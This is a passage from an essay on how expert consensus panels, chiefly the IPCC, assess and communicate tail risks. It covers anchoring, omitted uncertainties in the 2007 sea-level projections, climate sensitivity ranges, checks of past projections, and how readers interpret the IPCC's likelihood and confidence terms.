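Panels usually start from a figure published in a previous report. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that people adjust too little from a starting number, an effect known as anchoring. Oppenheimer and colleagues worried about its effect on policymakers, but it can also affect scientists. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, give the example of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If early work suggests three degrees, scientists will tend to keep that figure until there is strong evidence against it, and the longer they have accepted it, the stronger the evidence will need to be.

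Anchoring can make an estimate too low or too high. Suppose the evidence now supports a figure of 6%, but a panel moves only halfway there from the old figure. It will publish 4% if the old figure was 2%, and 8% if the old figure was 10%. Brysse and colleagues therefore doubt that anchoring alone can explain a long run of underestimates.

A more one-sided error can occur when a panel adds up several sources of harm but cannot estimate one of them. Leaving that source out of the total has the same effect as estimating it at zero, even if a footnote explains the omission. The IPCC did something like this in 2007 with future changes in the flow of polar ice. The two of the ten experts who put the chance at 30% might likewise decide that the evidence is too poor to justify any number. If they decline to answer, the arithmetic mean falls from 6.65% to 0.8%, even though no one has become less worried.

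An assessment can also overstate harm if it leaves out something that would reduce it. Warmer air may bring more snow to Antarctica, which would keep some water out of the sea. A panel that counted the melting ice but left out the snow because it was hard to model would predict too much sea level rise. Flood assessments can likewise overstate damage by assuming that nobody will build higher flood walls.

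Panels may also avoid a topic because they expect readers to misunderstand it. People tend either to dismiss very small probabilities or to exaggerate them. Patt (1997), in *Assessing Extreme Outcomes*, argues that this gives a consensus panel two reasons to leave out an unlikely disaster. Its members will probably not agree on how to present the risk, and the passage could make the whole report controversial. Campaigners for action have a reason to mention the disaster, since they gain if readers exaggerate the risk. Their opponents may mention it too, to portray the whole case for action as speculative. Patt's comparison of 38 climate assessments broadly supports the prediction that consensus panels are the most likely to omit such risks. But a minister who filled a panel with campaigners could probably get a consensus that overstated the extreme risks.

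### The standard of proof for alarming claims

Brysse and colleagues hypothesize that scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists value restraint and detachment, so they ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic conclusion than a dull one. As a result, they should err mostly towards too little alarm. Brysse and colleagues think this tendency may be stronger in groups writing assessments than in individual scientists.

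Even a modest double standard could keep many true findings out of a report. Suppose a panel reports ordinary findings when it is 60% sure of them, but wants to be 95% sure of alarming ones. If it considers twenty alarming findings, each with an 80% chance of being true, it will leave out all twenty, even though about sixteen are likely to be true.

Such a double standard arises partly because scientists expect more blame for a false alarm than for a missed danger. In February 1992, NASA scientists who had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic warned that an ozone hole might open there that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know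 of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too cautious.

Political pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because geologists showed a similar reluctance in a dispute with no obvious political stakes. In the 1980s, many of them resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that colleagues faced with a catastrophic explanation would prefer one that satisfied a "principle of minimum astonishment". This supports the claim that scientists distrust drama, but it doesn't necessarily show that they underestimate danger. The meteorite explanation was surprising as well as dramatic, and scientists are usually right to ask for more evidence when a claim is surprising.

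There is also disagreement about whether climate scientists have underestimated the danger overall. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the researcher Amber Kerr writes that predictions of the overall pace of warming have been broadly accurate since at least 1990.

The same caution would produce overstatement in a field that already accepts the alarming view, because the reassuring claim would then have to meet the higher standard. Professions also differ on which error they consider cautious. Many climate scientists call a low estimate "conservative", whereas Adam Finkel's "plausible conservatism" about toxic air pollutants favoured high estimates. A panel that met soon after a disaster nobody had predicted might also fear blame for missing the next one more than blame for a false alarm.

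### What everyone already knows

The experiments on job candidates described earlier grew out of work by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus. In 1985, they gave groups of students a similar puzzle about candidates for student president. The students could have found the best candidate by sharing what each of them alone knew, but they mostly discussed what they all knew already and usually chose someone else.

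Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. If *k* members know a fact and each has a chance *m* of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

If each member of a ten-person panel has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to everyone has about a 97% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one member.

The search for agreement can hide a tail risk, because often only one or two specialists know about an unusual way for things to go wrong. On a panel of ten, the two experts who fear a 30% chance of catastrophe may have read an accident report that the other eight have never seen. If they don't mention it, the others will take them for pessimists and press them to lower their estimate. But the unmentioned fact can just as well be reassuring. Every engineer on a panel may have seen photographs of a dam collapsing,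 while only one knows that a contractor has replaced the drains in the dam they are assessing. The panel will then probably overstate the risk.

A panel that has to agree may talk longer, which gives such facts more time to come up. But if the engineers all arrive thinking the dam is dangerous, they can agree on the sentence within five minutes, and the one who knows about the drains may never mention them.

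## What studies of past assessments found

Researchers have compared old reports, mostly about climate, with interviews, rival estimates and later events to find out whether panels more often understated or overstated the risks. They have studied one table in the IPCC's 2007 report especially closely.

### The ice sheet in the 2007 report

The West Antarctic ice sheet contains enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. Even a rapid disintegration would take centuries, but the start of one could add to sea level before 2100. In its 2001 report, the IPCC judged the ice sheet stable for this century and gave a highly uncertain upper limit for how fast it might lose ice after that.

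New observations soon undermined that judgement. In early 2002, a large section of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up in about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then flowed faster into the ocean, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce either the breakup or the faster flow, and parts of West Antarctica were also changing much faster than the models predicted.

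According to Brysse and colleagues, the 2007 report had at least four options. It could have used the models anyway with warnings attached, printed several rough estimates side by side, or presented its total as a probable lower bound. Instead, it left future changes in the flow of polar ice out of the total, apart from a small allowance for the flow continuing at its recent rate. The result was a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, labelled in a table as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

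The text near the table gave part of the missing figure. If ice flow increased in proportion to the warming, the upper ends of the ranges would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher. The authors wrote that they could not exclude larger values, that they understood the process too poorly to give an upper bound, and that there was no consensus on the size of the effect.

In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O’Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed scientists and analysed IPCC documents to find out why the IPCC authors gave no projection for West Antarctica. They concluded that the new data were the main reason, but that the way the IPCC had organised the work made the uncertainty harder to handle. Many of the IPCC authors were new, and the IPCC had split sea level, which had its own chapter in 2001, across several chapters. Other IPCC authors in the same assessment cycle had made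 projections despite limited agreement. Those assessing climate sensitivity showed the whole spread of estimates, and the working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence.

The interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. That counts against the idea that worried scientists gave in to their colleagues, although people may not notice such pressure or want to admit it. Instead, consensus seems to have mattered because the authors treated the lack of agreement among experts as a reason to give no number. Several of them told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Some of the rival estimates were not yet peer-reviewed, and important papers missed the IPCC's deadline.

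Many readers took 59 centimetres as the maximum sea-level rise. In September 2007, Oppenheimer and colleagues complained that the upper limit had fallen from 88 centimetres in 2001, even though scientists had just discovered that they understood the ice less well than they had thought. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprinted much of their article. The comparison was a little unfair, because the IPCC had changed how it calculated the range and had noted that the 2001 range would have been similar under the new method.

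Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group on climate science, and several colleagues answered in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the criticism was misleading. According to Skeptical Science's summary of their defence, the IPCC had stated that its authors could not agree on how much rapid melting might add to sea level. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that people often ignore qualifications and remember numbers, and that public discussion frequently cited the 59 centimetres without any caveat. A coastal planner who copied the table into a spreadsheet would have lost the warning given in the text.

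Some people who did not think the IPCC was generally too cautious also criticized it. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, blamed the IPCC's overconfidence in 2001 and its failure in 2007 to explain what had changed. Curry, who later wrote the US Energy Department's climate report with four others, wanted the IPCC to publish the full range of plausible scenarios, including rough calculations.

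Oppenheimer and colleagues gave other examples besides sea level. They pointed out that the 2007 projections of warming left out carbon from thawing permafrost, which would make warming look too small. But they also criticised models of the cost of cutting emissions for leaving out the technical progress that climate policy itself would encourage, which would tend to make the cuts look too expensive. They proposed holding full assessments no more than once a decade and commissioning shorter reports in between, perhaps from competing teams.

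### Looking for a pattern

Brysse and colleagues asked whether the 2007 table was typical. They collected earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations and interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone or the ice sheet. The clearest underestimate was again for sea level. The 2001 report had projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperature had risen in the upper part of the projected range. Summer sea ice in the Arctic had shrunk much faster than the models predicted.

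These comparisons are not fully independent. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues checked the sea-level projections in 2007, and the *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review by a group of climate scientists, checked them again with a slightly longer satellite record. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that the data overlapped substantially but thought it noteworthy that two groups reached much the same judgement. That agreement is good evidence that these projections were wrong, but not that panels usually err in the same direction.

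Some of the other examples look weaker now. Carbon dioxide emissions were close to the IPCC's highest scenarios before the 2008 financial crisis, but those scenarios were not forecasts, and emissions later fell well below them. Arctic sea ice reached record lows in 2007 and 2012, but the 2012 record still stood in 2025. The comparison made in 2012 was therefore based on unusually low ice. Mark England and colleagues reported in 2025 that September ice had declined little over the previous two decades, and thought natural variability could explain the pause.

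The survey also included results that did not fit the hypothesis. Roger Pielke Jr. found in 2008 that the IPCC's first report, from 1990, projected too much warming and sea level rise. The IPCC's 2007 conclusions on hurricanes were somewhat more forceful than those of ten specialists who reviewed the evidence in 2010. Brysse and colleagues reported these cases fairly and concluded only that underestimates were more common than overestimates.

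The interviews give more direct evidence of what happens inside a panel. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two of the reports, thought each IPCC report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. We would expect such accounts if panels moderated their members' views. But these are the recollections of two scientists, neither an ice-sheet specialist, and nobody recorded the authors' private estimates at the time.

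### Acid rain, ozone and the ice sheet again

The same group of researchers and several colleagues examined three histories at greater length in *Discerning Experts* (2019), using documents and interviews. In their Scientific American article about the book, they wrote that scientists tended to underestimate how severe threats were and how fast they might develop. They also found no reason to doubt that the assessments accurately reflected the views of the experts in each field. If so, much of the underestimation began among the experts themselves, before any panel sought wording everyone could accept.

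The history of acid rain assessment is mostly about who controls the summary. In 1980 the US government set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, which spent about half a billion dollars over a decade. Its 1987 interim report was reassuring about damage to lakes. Critics objected that the summary counted lakes as acidic only below pH 5, although some fish suffer in less acid water, and that the survey had left out lakes smaller than four hectares. The programme's director resigned shortly afterwards. His critics blamed him for the summary's tone, so the case is a poor example of how seeking agreement affects an assessment.

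The record on acid rain also includes overstatement. In the early 1980s, some German scientists warned that large areas of forest would soon die. Trees were damaged in some places, but the general collapse never came. A historian who started with that warning instead of the American lake survey could easily have concluded that scientists exaggerate.

Early assessments of the ozone layer did not foresee the large losses over Antarctica. In 1974, chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Successive National Academies panels gave central estimates of the eventual ozone loss if emissions continued: about 7% in 1976, over 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was already disappearing each spring.

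The panels estimated a gradual loss of ozone averaged over the whole planet, so their figures are not directly comparable with a seasonal hole over one continent. Still, nobody reading them would have expected the hole. It depended on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which most researchers had discounted years before and left out of nearly all their models. Some scientists had worried about such reactions, and a report with a minority statement might have mentioned them. But no panel could have calculated the ozone hole from the science of 1984, whatever its decision rule. The panels also do not seem to have clung to earlier figures, since their estimates rose and fell by large amounts as laboratories measured reaction rates more accurately.

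In the third history, warnings about West Antarctica go back to the glaciologist John Mercer, who suggested in 1978 that global warming could cause a disastrous disintegration of the ice sheet. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) suspected a "John Mercer effect", in which colleagues treated scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer. A lawyer had once challenged Hansen to name a glaciologist who agreed publicly that the sea was likely to rise more than a metre this century under continued high emissions. He could not name one, though he sensed deep concern in private conversations. If Hansen read his colleagues correctly, they were holding back even in their own papers and interviews, which did not need a panel's agreement.

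### Forty years of climate sensitivity

Expert assessments of climate sensitivity (the warming from doubled carbon dioxide) go back further than those of the ice sheet. In 1979, a National Academies panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The panel had few models, mainly one by Syukuro Manabe that gave about 2°C and one by Hansen that gave about 4°C. Manabe later recalled that Charney had simply widened the range between them by half a degree at each end.

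| Year | Source | Range | Best estimate | Probability attached to the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney panel | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C | None |
| 1990 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None |
| 1996 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None |
| 2001 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | None | Likely |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5°C | 3°C | Likely |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | None | Likely |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | Likely |

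Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues studied the first half of this history in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998). They found that scientists had kept the same range while changing the reasons for it. By 1990, for example, individual models gave results from 1.9 to 5.2°C, but the IPCC's authors used their judgement to keep the old limits. They did not claim that the range was wrong, and argued that its stability was useful because it gave scientists and negotiators a fixed point as the research progressed.

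The table shows one effect of this that matters for tail risk. The Charney panel did not say how likely the true value was to fall outside its range, and a reader could have taken 4.5°C as the highest possible value. The 2001 report gave the same range but called it only "likely", which left perhaps a one-in-six chance of a higher value. Because the numbers were the same, a minister comparing the two reports would probably not have noticed that the later one allowed for warming above 4.5°C.

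Scientists were not necessarily wrong to keep the same range for climate sensitivity. They may have kept it because nobody dared to change it, or because new research had not reduced the uncertainty. The IPCC's changes after 1998 mostly support the second explanation, since authors firmly attached to the traditional range would not have abandoned it. The IPCC raised the lower limit to 2°C in 2007, then lowered it again in 2013, when some studies of recent warming pointed to lower values.

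The 2021 assessment narrowed the range by combining evidence in a new way, though its best estimate was the same as Charney's. In 2020, Steven Sherwood and colleagues had published an analysis that combined what scientists knew about clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. Each kind of evidence was too weak to narrow the range much alone, but a very high or very low sensitivity would have been hard to reconcile with all three.

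Judging by current evidence, the old range also did not understate the chance of very high sensitivity. Brysse and colleagues cite an experiment with thousands of versions of a simple climate model that gave a probability of nearly 5% to a sensitivity above 8°C, and they note that the IPCC did little with such high values in 2007. In 2021, the IPCC judged it at least 90% probable that sensitivity lies between 2 and 5°C. On that assessment, it was right to give little weight to 8°C in 2007. Hansen and colleagues disagreed with the new range in 2025 and put sensitivity at about 4.5°C. If they are right, the IPCC narrowed the range too soon in 2021, after four decades in which people criticised earlier assessments for not narrowing it.

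### Counting cautious words

For *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted the standard terms that IPCC authors attach to many findings to express confidence (from "very low" to "very high") or likelihood (from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain"). They found 3,191 of these terms in the 2013 report on climate science. In its Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms made up no more than 8% in any part of the report they compared.

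They called this tone remarkably conservative and gave three reasons: the IPCC's own guidelines, the complexity of the climate, and fear of attack by people who reject climate science. The first two have little to do with timidity. Under the guidelines, authors should state overwhelmingly supported findings as fact, without a qualifier, so a count of qualifiers misses the IPCC's most certain conclusions. The guidelines also encourage authors to report unlikely but severe outcomes, so a report that covered these well could score as more timid than one that ignored them. Complexity adds qualifiers too, because a single certain effect may have ten possible causes, each labelled uncertain.

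Counting cautious words cannot show whether they were too cautious. If a panel calls 100 findings "likely" and 75 turn out to be true, the word was accurate, but if 98 do, the panel was too cautious. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues did not check how the findings turned out, and for many it is too early to know. They also had no count from a comparable panel that worked without a consensus requirement.

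### Old projections and what happened

Projections of sea level and temperature are easier to check, and recent work on them is more favourable to the IPCC than the studies from around 2010. In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues checked the sea-level projection in the IPCC's second report, from 1996. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the report had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9. The agreement was partly luck, because the report had underestimated the rise from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres and so must have overestimated the rise from other sources by more than 1.

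The IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections have also been close to observations so far. They implied a rise of about 4.0 millimetres a year from 2007 to 2022, and satellites measured about 3.7. This difference means little, because estimates of the observed rate range from 3.5 to 4.1 millimetres, depending on the method used to remove natural variations such as El Niño. The projections were too high in some regions and too low in others.

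The 2007 report did worse on sea level. *Research* (2012), a news release about work by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and two partners, gives the observed rate of rise as 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% above the report's central projection of 2 millimetres. The researchers also found that temperatures were consistent with the projections.

In a 2017 analysis for Carbon Brief, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather compared the temperature projections in all five IPCC reports with observations. The table shows his results beside the checks of sea level.

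| IPCC report | Projected warming compared with observations up to 2016 | Projected sea level rise compared with observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 17% too high | Too high |
| 1996 | 28% too low | Slightly too low |
| 2001 | 14% too low | Much too low |
| 2007 | 8% too high | Much too low |
| 2013 | 16% too high | About right |

The periods differ from report to report, and some temperature comparisons include years before the report appeared. Several very warm years since 2016 have probably reduced the excesses for 2007 and 2013. But nothing in the temperature column suggests a lasting preference for low numbers. Hausfather and colleagues, in a 2020 study, examined 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 were consistent with the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 once they allowed for modellers not having known how much greenhouse gas people would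 emit.

The IPCC's underestimates of sea level rise are mostly in its 2001 and 2007 reports, written when scientists were only starting to learn how quickly polar ice could move. The IPCC still worked by consensus when it raised its projections in 2013, and the new figures have held up. This is some of the better evidence that missing science, more than the consensus rule, kept the earlier figures low.

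None of these checks reaches as far as 2100, and the accuracy of a central projection over twenty years provides little evidence about the risk of extreme rise. The World Climate Research Programme notes that trends in tide-gauge data from 1970 to 2023, extended to 2050, support the middle of the IPCC's current projections. But the rise is accelerating, and scientists are still unsure how the ice will behave. ICCI, a network that campaigns to protect the world's ice, summarises an April 2026 study in *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100*. The study warns that ice-sheet models still leave out some processes and that planners may need to prepare for at least a metre of rise this century. Both could be right, since an ice sheet might behave as expected until 2050 and then lose ice much faster.

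### Mistakes in the alarming direction

The IPCC's best-known error overstated the danger. A chapter of its 2007 report on impacts said the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The chapter took the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, and it seems to have originally been 2350, in a 1996 paper. Reviewers had queried the passage, but it stayed in until the IPCC withdrew it in January 2010.

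This error was in a regional chapter and never appeared in the Summary for Policymakers, and it did not result from a search for agreement. Delegates reviewing the sentence line by line might well have caught it. A demanding approval procedure can remove true but alarming findings, as the Berlin session did with its charts of emissions, but it can also remove false ones. Researchers who look only for omitted dangers will overlook that benefit.

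Several hundred mostly American scientists wrote in *An Open Letter from Scientists in the United States* (2010) that a handful of mistakes in the IPCC's 2007 report, among hundreds of unchallenged statements, did not affect the conclusion that the world is warming. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the regional chapters on impacts more systematically that year and found no errors that undermined the main conclusions. However, it noted that the summary mostly singled out negative effects, because the authors had chosen to concentrate on the most important risks without making this choice clear enough to readers. The IPCC's working group on impacts therefore emphasized the more alarming findings in 2007, while its working group on climate science left rapid changes in ice flow out of its table of sea-level projections.

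Individual scientists also publish alarming projections that are later lowered. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 under very high emissions. Their revised 2021 model gave about a third of a metre. A panel that had included the first figure in its central estimate would have had to remove most of it.

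### How much was due to consensus

Having two similar panels assess the same evidence at the same time, with only one required to reach consensus, would help separate the effect of consensus from the effect of missing science. Nobody has done this for a major climate assessment. Most of the cases in the literature also became famous because the danger turned out to be larger than expected, so they do not show how often assessments underestimate danger.

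Other groups published higher figures after 2007. RealClimate (2010), a site run by climate scientists, listed four broad assessments that allowed for more than a metre of sea level rise by 2100, including one for the Dutch government and one by the international committee on Antarctic research. Group work therefore does not always lead to low figures. But these groups could use papers published after the IPCC's deadline, and this alone might explain the difference.

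The upper projections in individual studies have also tended to be higher than the IPCC's. This may be partly because some studies report the top 5% of outcomes, while the IPCC usually reports a likely range. And with more than 70 such studies published, the highest would exceed the IPCC's figure even if the IPCC had judged the evidence perfectly.

Two documents from 2019 allow a closer comparison. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 ice-sheet experts individually for their probabilities, then pooled the answers. For a world 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, the middle two-thirds of the pooled distribution ran from 0.8 to 1.7 metres of sea level rise by 2100. An IPCC special report gave a likely range of 0.6 to 1.1 metres for a high-emission scenario with somewhat less warming. The range based on individual answers had a much higher upper end, as the critics of consensus would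 predict. But Bamber's experts were a different group, so they may have been franker than the IPCC's authors or just more pessimistic. Nobody will know for decades which range was better.

The IPCC's 2007 sea-level table allows a rough estimate of how much its authors left out by choice. The top of the highest range was 59 centimetres, and the authors calculated that faster ice flow could have raised it to nearly 80. They put this calculation in the text instead of the table. In 2013, with better models and observations, the IPCC's likely range for a similar high-emission scenario reached 98 centimetres. The ice-flow calculation from 2007 accounts for up to half of the difference between 59 and 98. The rest came from later research, or from differences between the two reports' scenarios and end dates.

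The authors' reluctance to put a disputed number in the table cannot explain why the number was disputed, and it had no part in the failure to foresee the ozone hole. In 2007, it affected how the report presented an uncertainty that the authors knew about. That effect was large enough to mislead someone designing a sea wall, but it is not evidence that consensus panels in general miss half of the danger.

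Researchers could measure the effect more directly by asking each author of an assessment, before drafting starts, for a private estimate of the worst outcome with at least a 5% chance, then comparing the answers with the published text. If the private estimates were regularly higher, the search for agreement would be the most likely cause, but if they matched the text, critics would have to look for the problem in the science.

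## Stating confidence and low-probability outcomes

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down a private assessment of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. It does not ask anyone to publish these notes or compare them with the finished text, so readers depend on the standard terms that authors use to express uncertainty in their findings. A panel that has agreed on every sentence can still use these terms to tell readers that it may be wrong.

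### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC's likelihood scale gives the probability of a well-defined outcome, which authors can estimate from statistics, models or the judgement of experts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

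Authors use a five-level confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high", to describe how well founded a finding is. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

Dice illustrate the difference between confidence and likelihood. One can have very high confidence that a pair of fair dice is extremely unlikely to show two sixes. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, used this example in a 2010 review to argue that the confidence scale is redundant, since one could just call two sixes extremely unlikely. But if the dice belonged to a stranger and could be loaded, one might still guess 1 in 36 and have much less confidence in the figure.

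Authors should give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. This link between the two scales is important for tail risks because the evidence on extreme outcomes is usually poor. As a result, the outcomes that matter most to a cautious planner often have no stated probability.

### What a confidence level hides

A panel could report the same "medium confidence" that seepage is weakening the foundations of two dams, even though the evidence and agreement differ. Suppose engineers have carried out ten good surveys of seepage under the first dam, but half the published studies interpret the results as erosion and half as harmless drainage, so the evidence is robust and the agreement is low. The second dam has had one small survey, and everyone who has written about it accepts the result, so the evidence is limited and the agreement is high.

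An official should respond differently to the two dams. At the first, an eleventh survey would probably not settle the disagreement until somebody works out why the two groups interpret the first ten differently. At the second, everybody relies on the same data, so their agreement means little and another survey would be useful.

The guidance lets authors print the two ratings ("robust evidence, low agreement") instead of a confidence level, but recommends giving the level where they can assign one. They must explain their ratings in the chapter, which few officials will read. As a remedy, Katharine Mach, Christopher Field and two colleagues proposed in 2017 to replace the confidence levels with five unranked categories of scientific understanding, including a separate one called "divergent", according to Herrando-Pérez and colleagues.

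The IPCC's ratings of agreement and confidence do not necessarily reveal a split among a report's authors. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for two IPCC workshops, explains that "agreement" means agreement in the literature, as judged by the report's authors. If half of them would choose "very high" confidence and half "low", they can settle on "medium", and readers will take it as a shared judgement.

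### The InterAcademy Council's review

The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council for a review after an error about Himalayan glaciers came to light. The Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) found that each of the IPCC's working groups had expressed uncertainty differently in 2007. The group on climate science mostly used likelihood, the group on impacts mostly used confidence, and the group on mitigation used only ratings of evidence and agreement.

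At that time the confidence levels had numbers, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The group on impacts assigned high confidence to a statement that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020", based on a small number of unpublished studies. The reviewers noted that "up to" arguably made the statement certain to be true. Other high-confidence statements, such as one that health risks from heatwaves would increase in central and eastern Europe, gave no date or emissions scenario.

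Vague wording makes it easier for authors to agree on a sentence. It also makes the sentence more likely to be true, so they can honestly give it a higher confidence rating even though it tells readers less.

The reviewers also found it unclear whose judgements the ratings represented. They recommended formal expert elicitation for key results where practical, and cited studies in which informal procedures, especially those designed to reach consensus, often produced estimates that gave less probability to extreme outcomes. These studies support the critics of consensus more directly than most of the climate cases do, although they concern ways of questioning experts rather than finished assessments.

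According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the AR5 guidance made evidence and agreement the basis of every key finding and required authors to explain their ratings. It also removed the numbers from the confidence scale. This stopped authors from implying an 80% probability for a vague claim, but made their confidence harder to check against whether the findings proved correct.

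Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* (2020) examined three IPCC special reports and noted that the framework for expressing uncertainty had not changed since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. In interviews, IPCC authors described two fundamentally different understandings of how the confidence and likelihood scales fit together.

### How readers interpret the words

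Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understood likelihood terms as the IPCC intended. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the 2007 report, some slightly altered, and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the IPCC authors had in mind. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Of the 65 people who saw only the sentences, 3% gave a range for the term that was entirely above 90%. Of another 67 who could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, only 6% gave such a range.

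A larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages, tested whether printing the numbers beside the words would help. One group had the IPCC's table, while the other saw the range in each sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's definitions.

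| Term | Words, with a separate table | Words and numbers together |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Adding the numbers roughly doubled the matches for the two extreme terms. But even with the definition in the same sentence, more than half the estimates for every term were wrong. Some participants may have answered with their own beliefs rather than what they thought the authors meant. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that one of the researchers thought people's opinions had influenced their answers.

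Most people interpreted likelihood terms as closer to 50% than intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Readers would underestimate the chance of more heatwaves if a panel called them very likely, but overestimate the chance of a disaster it called very unlikely. Misreading these terms is therefore a poor explanation for the neglect of tail risks.

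Budescu also proposed redefining the terms to fit ordinary usage, with "likely" meaning perhaps 60% to 85%. In British and Australian samples, definitions based on everyday usage matched about 40% of people's estimates, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The terms would lose some precision at the extremes, because "very likely" would have to cover probabilities well below 90%.

IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the findings. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, quote one who wanted the IPCC to consider the findings carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change because no policymaker at a recent approval session had raised a serious objection. That is weak evidence, since people who misunderstand a word don't usually know there is anything to object to.

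### Sea level in the 2013 report

Specialists misread the IPCC too. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) examined five regional assessments that used the sea-level projections from the IPCC's 2013 report without an IPCC author on the team to interpret them. The likely range in the 2013 chapter was meant to have about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, but four of the five teams took it to have a 90% chance. They therefore put the chance of sea-level rise exceeding the range at about one in twenty instead of one in six.

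The mistake was understandable. The 2013 report took a range that covered 90% of its model results and called it only "likely", because the models might share errors. A footnote in the summary mentioned this.

The IPCC had also warned that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre this century. This warning was in the summary's table as well as the text, unlike the one in 2007. Four of the five regional teams considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one cited the IPCC's warning as its reason. The other three seem to have learned about the danger elsewhere, so a note attached to a table may not be enough to draw attention to a warning either.

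### The two ranges of 2021

The IPCC's 2021 report gave two ranges for sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, both relative to the average for 1995 to 2014. The likely range was 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The low-confidence range, which included poorly understood ice-sheet processes, was 0.63 to 1.60 metres. The Summary for Policymakers added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out".

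The authors built both ranges from probability boxes, or p-boxes, which combine the results of several methods without averaging them. For each method, they found the value with a 17% chance of the rise being lower (*q*₁₇) and the value with a 17% chance of it being higher (*q*₈₃). They then reported the range

from the lowest *q*₁₇ to the highest *q*₈₃.

If one method gives 40 to 80 centimetres and another gives 50 to 100, the p-box runs from 40 to 100. Each method assigns at least a 66% probability to that range. This is the union rule described earlier, applied to methods instead of people.

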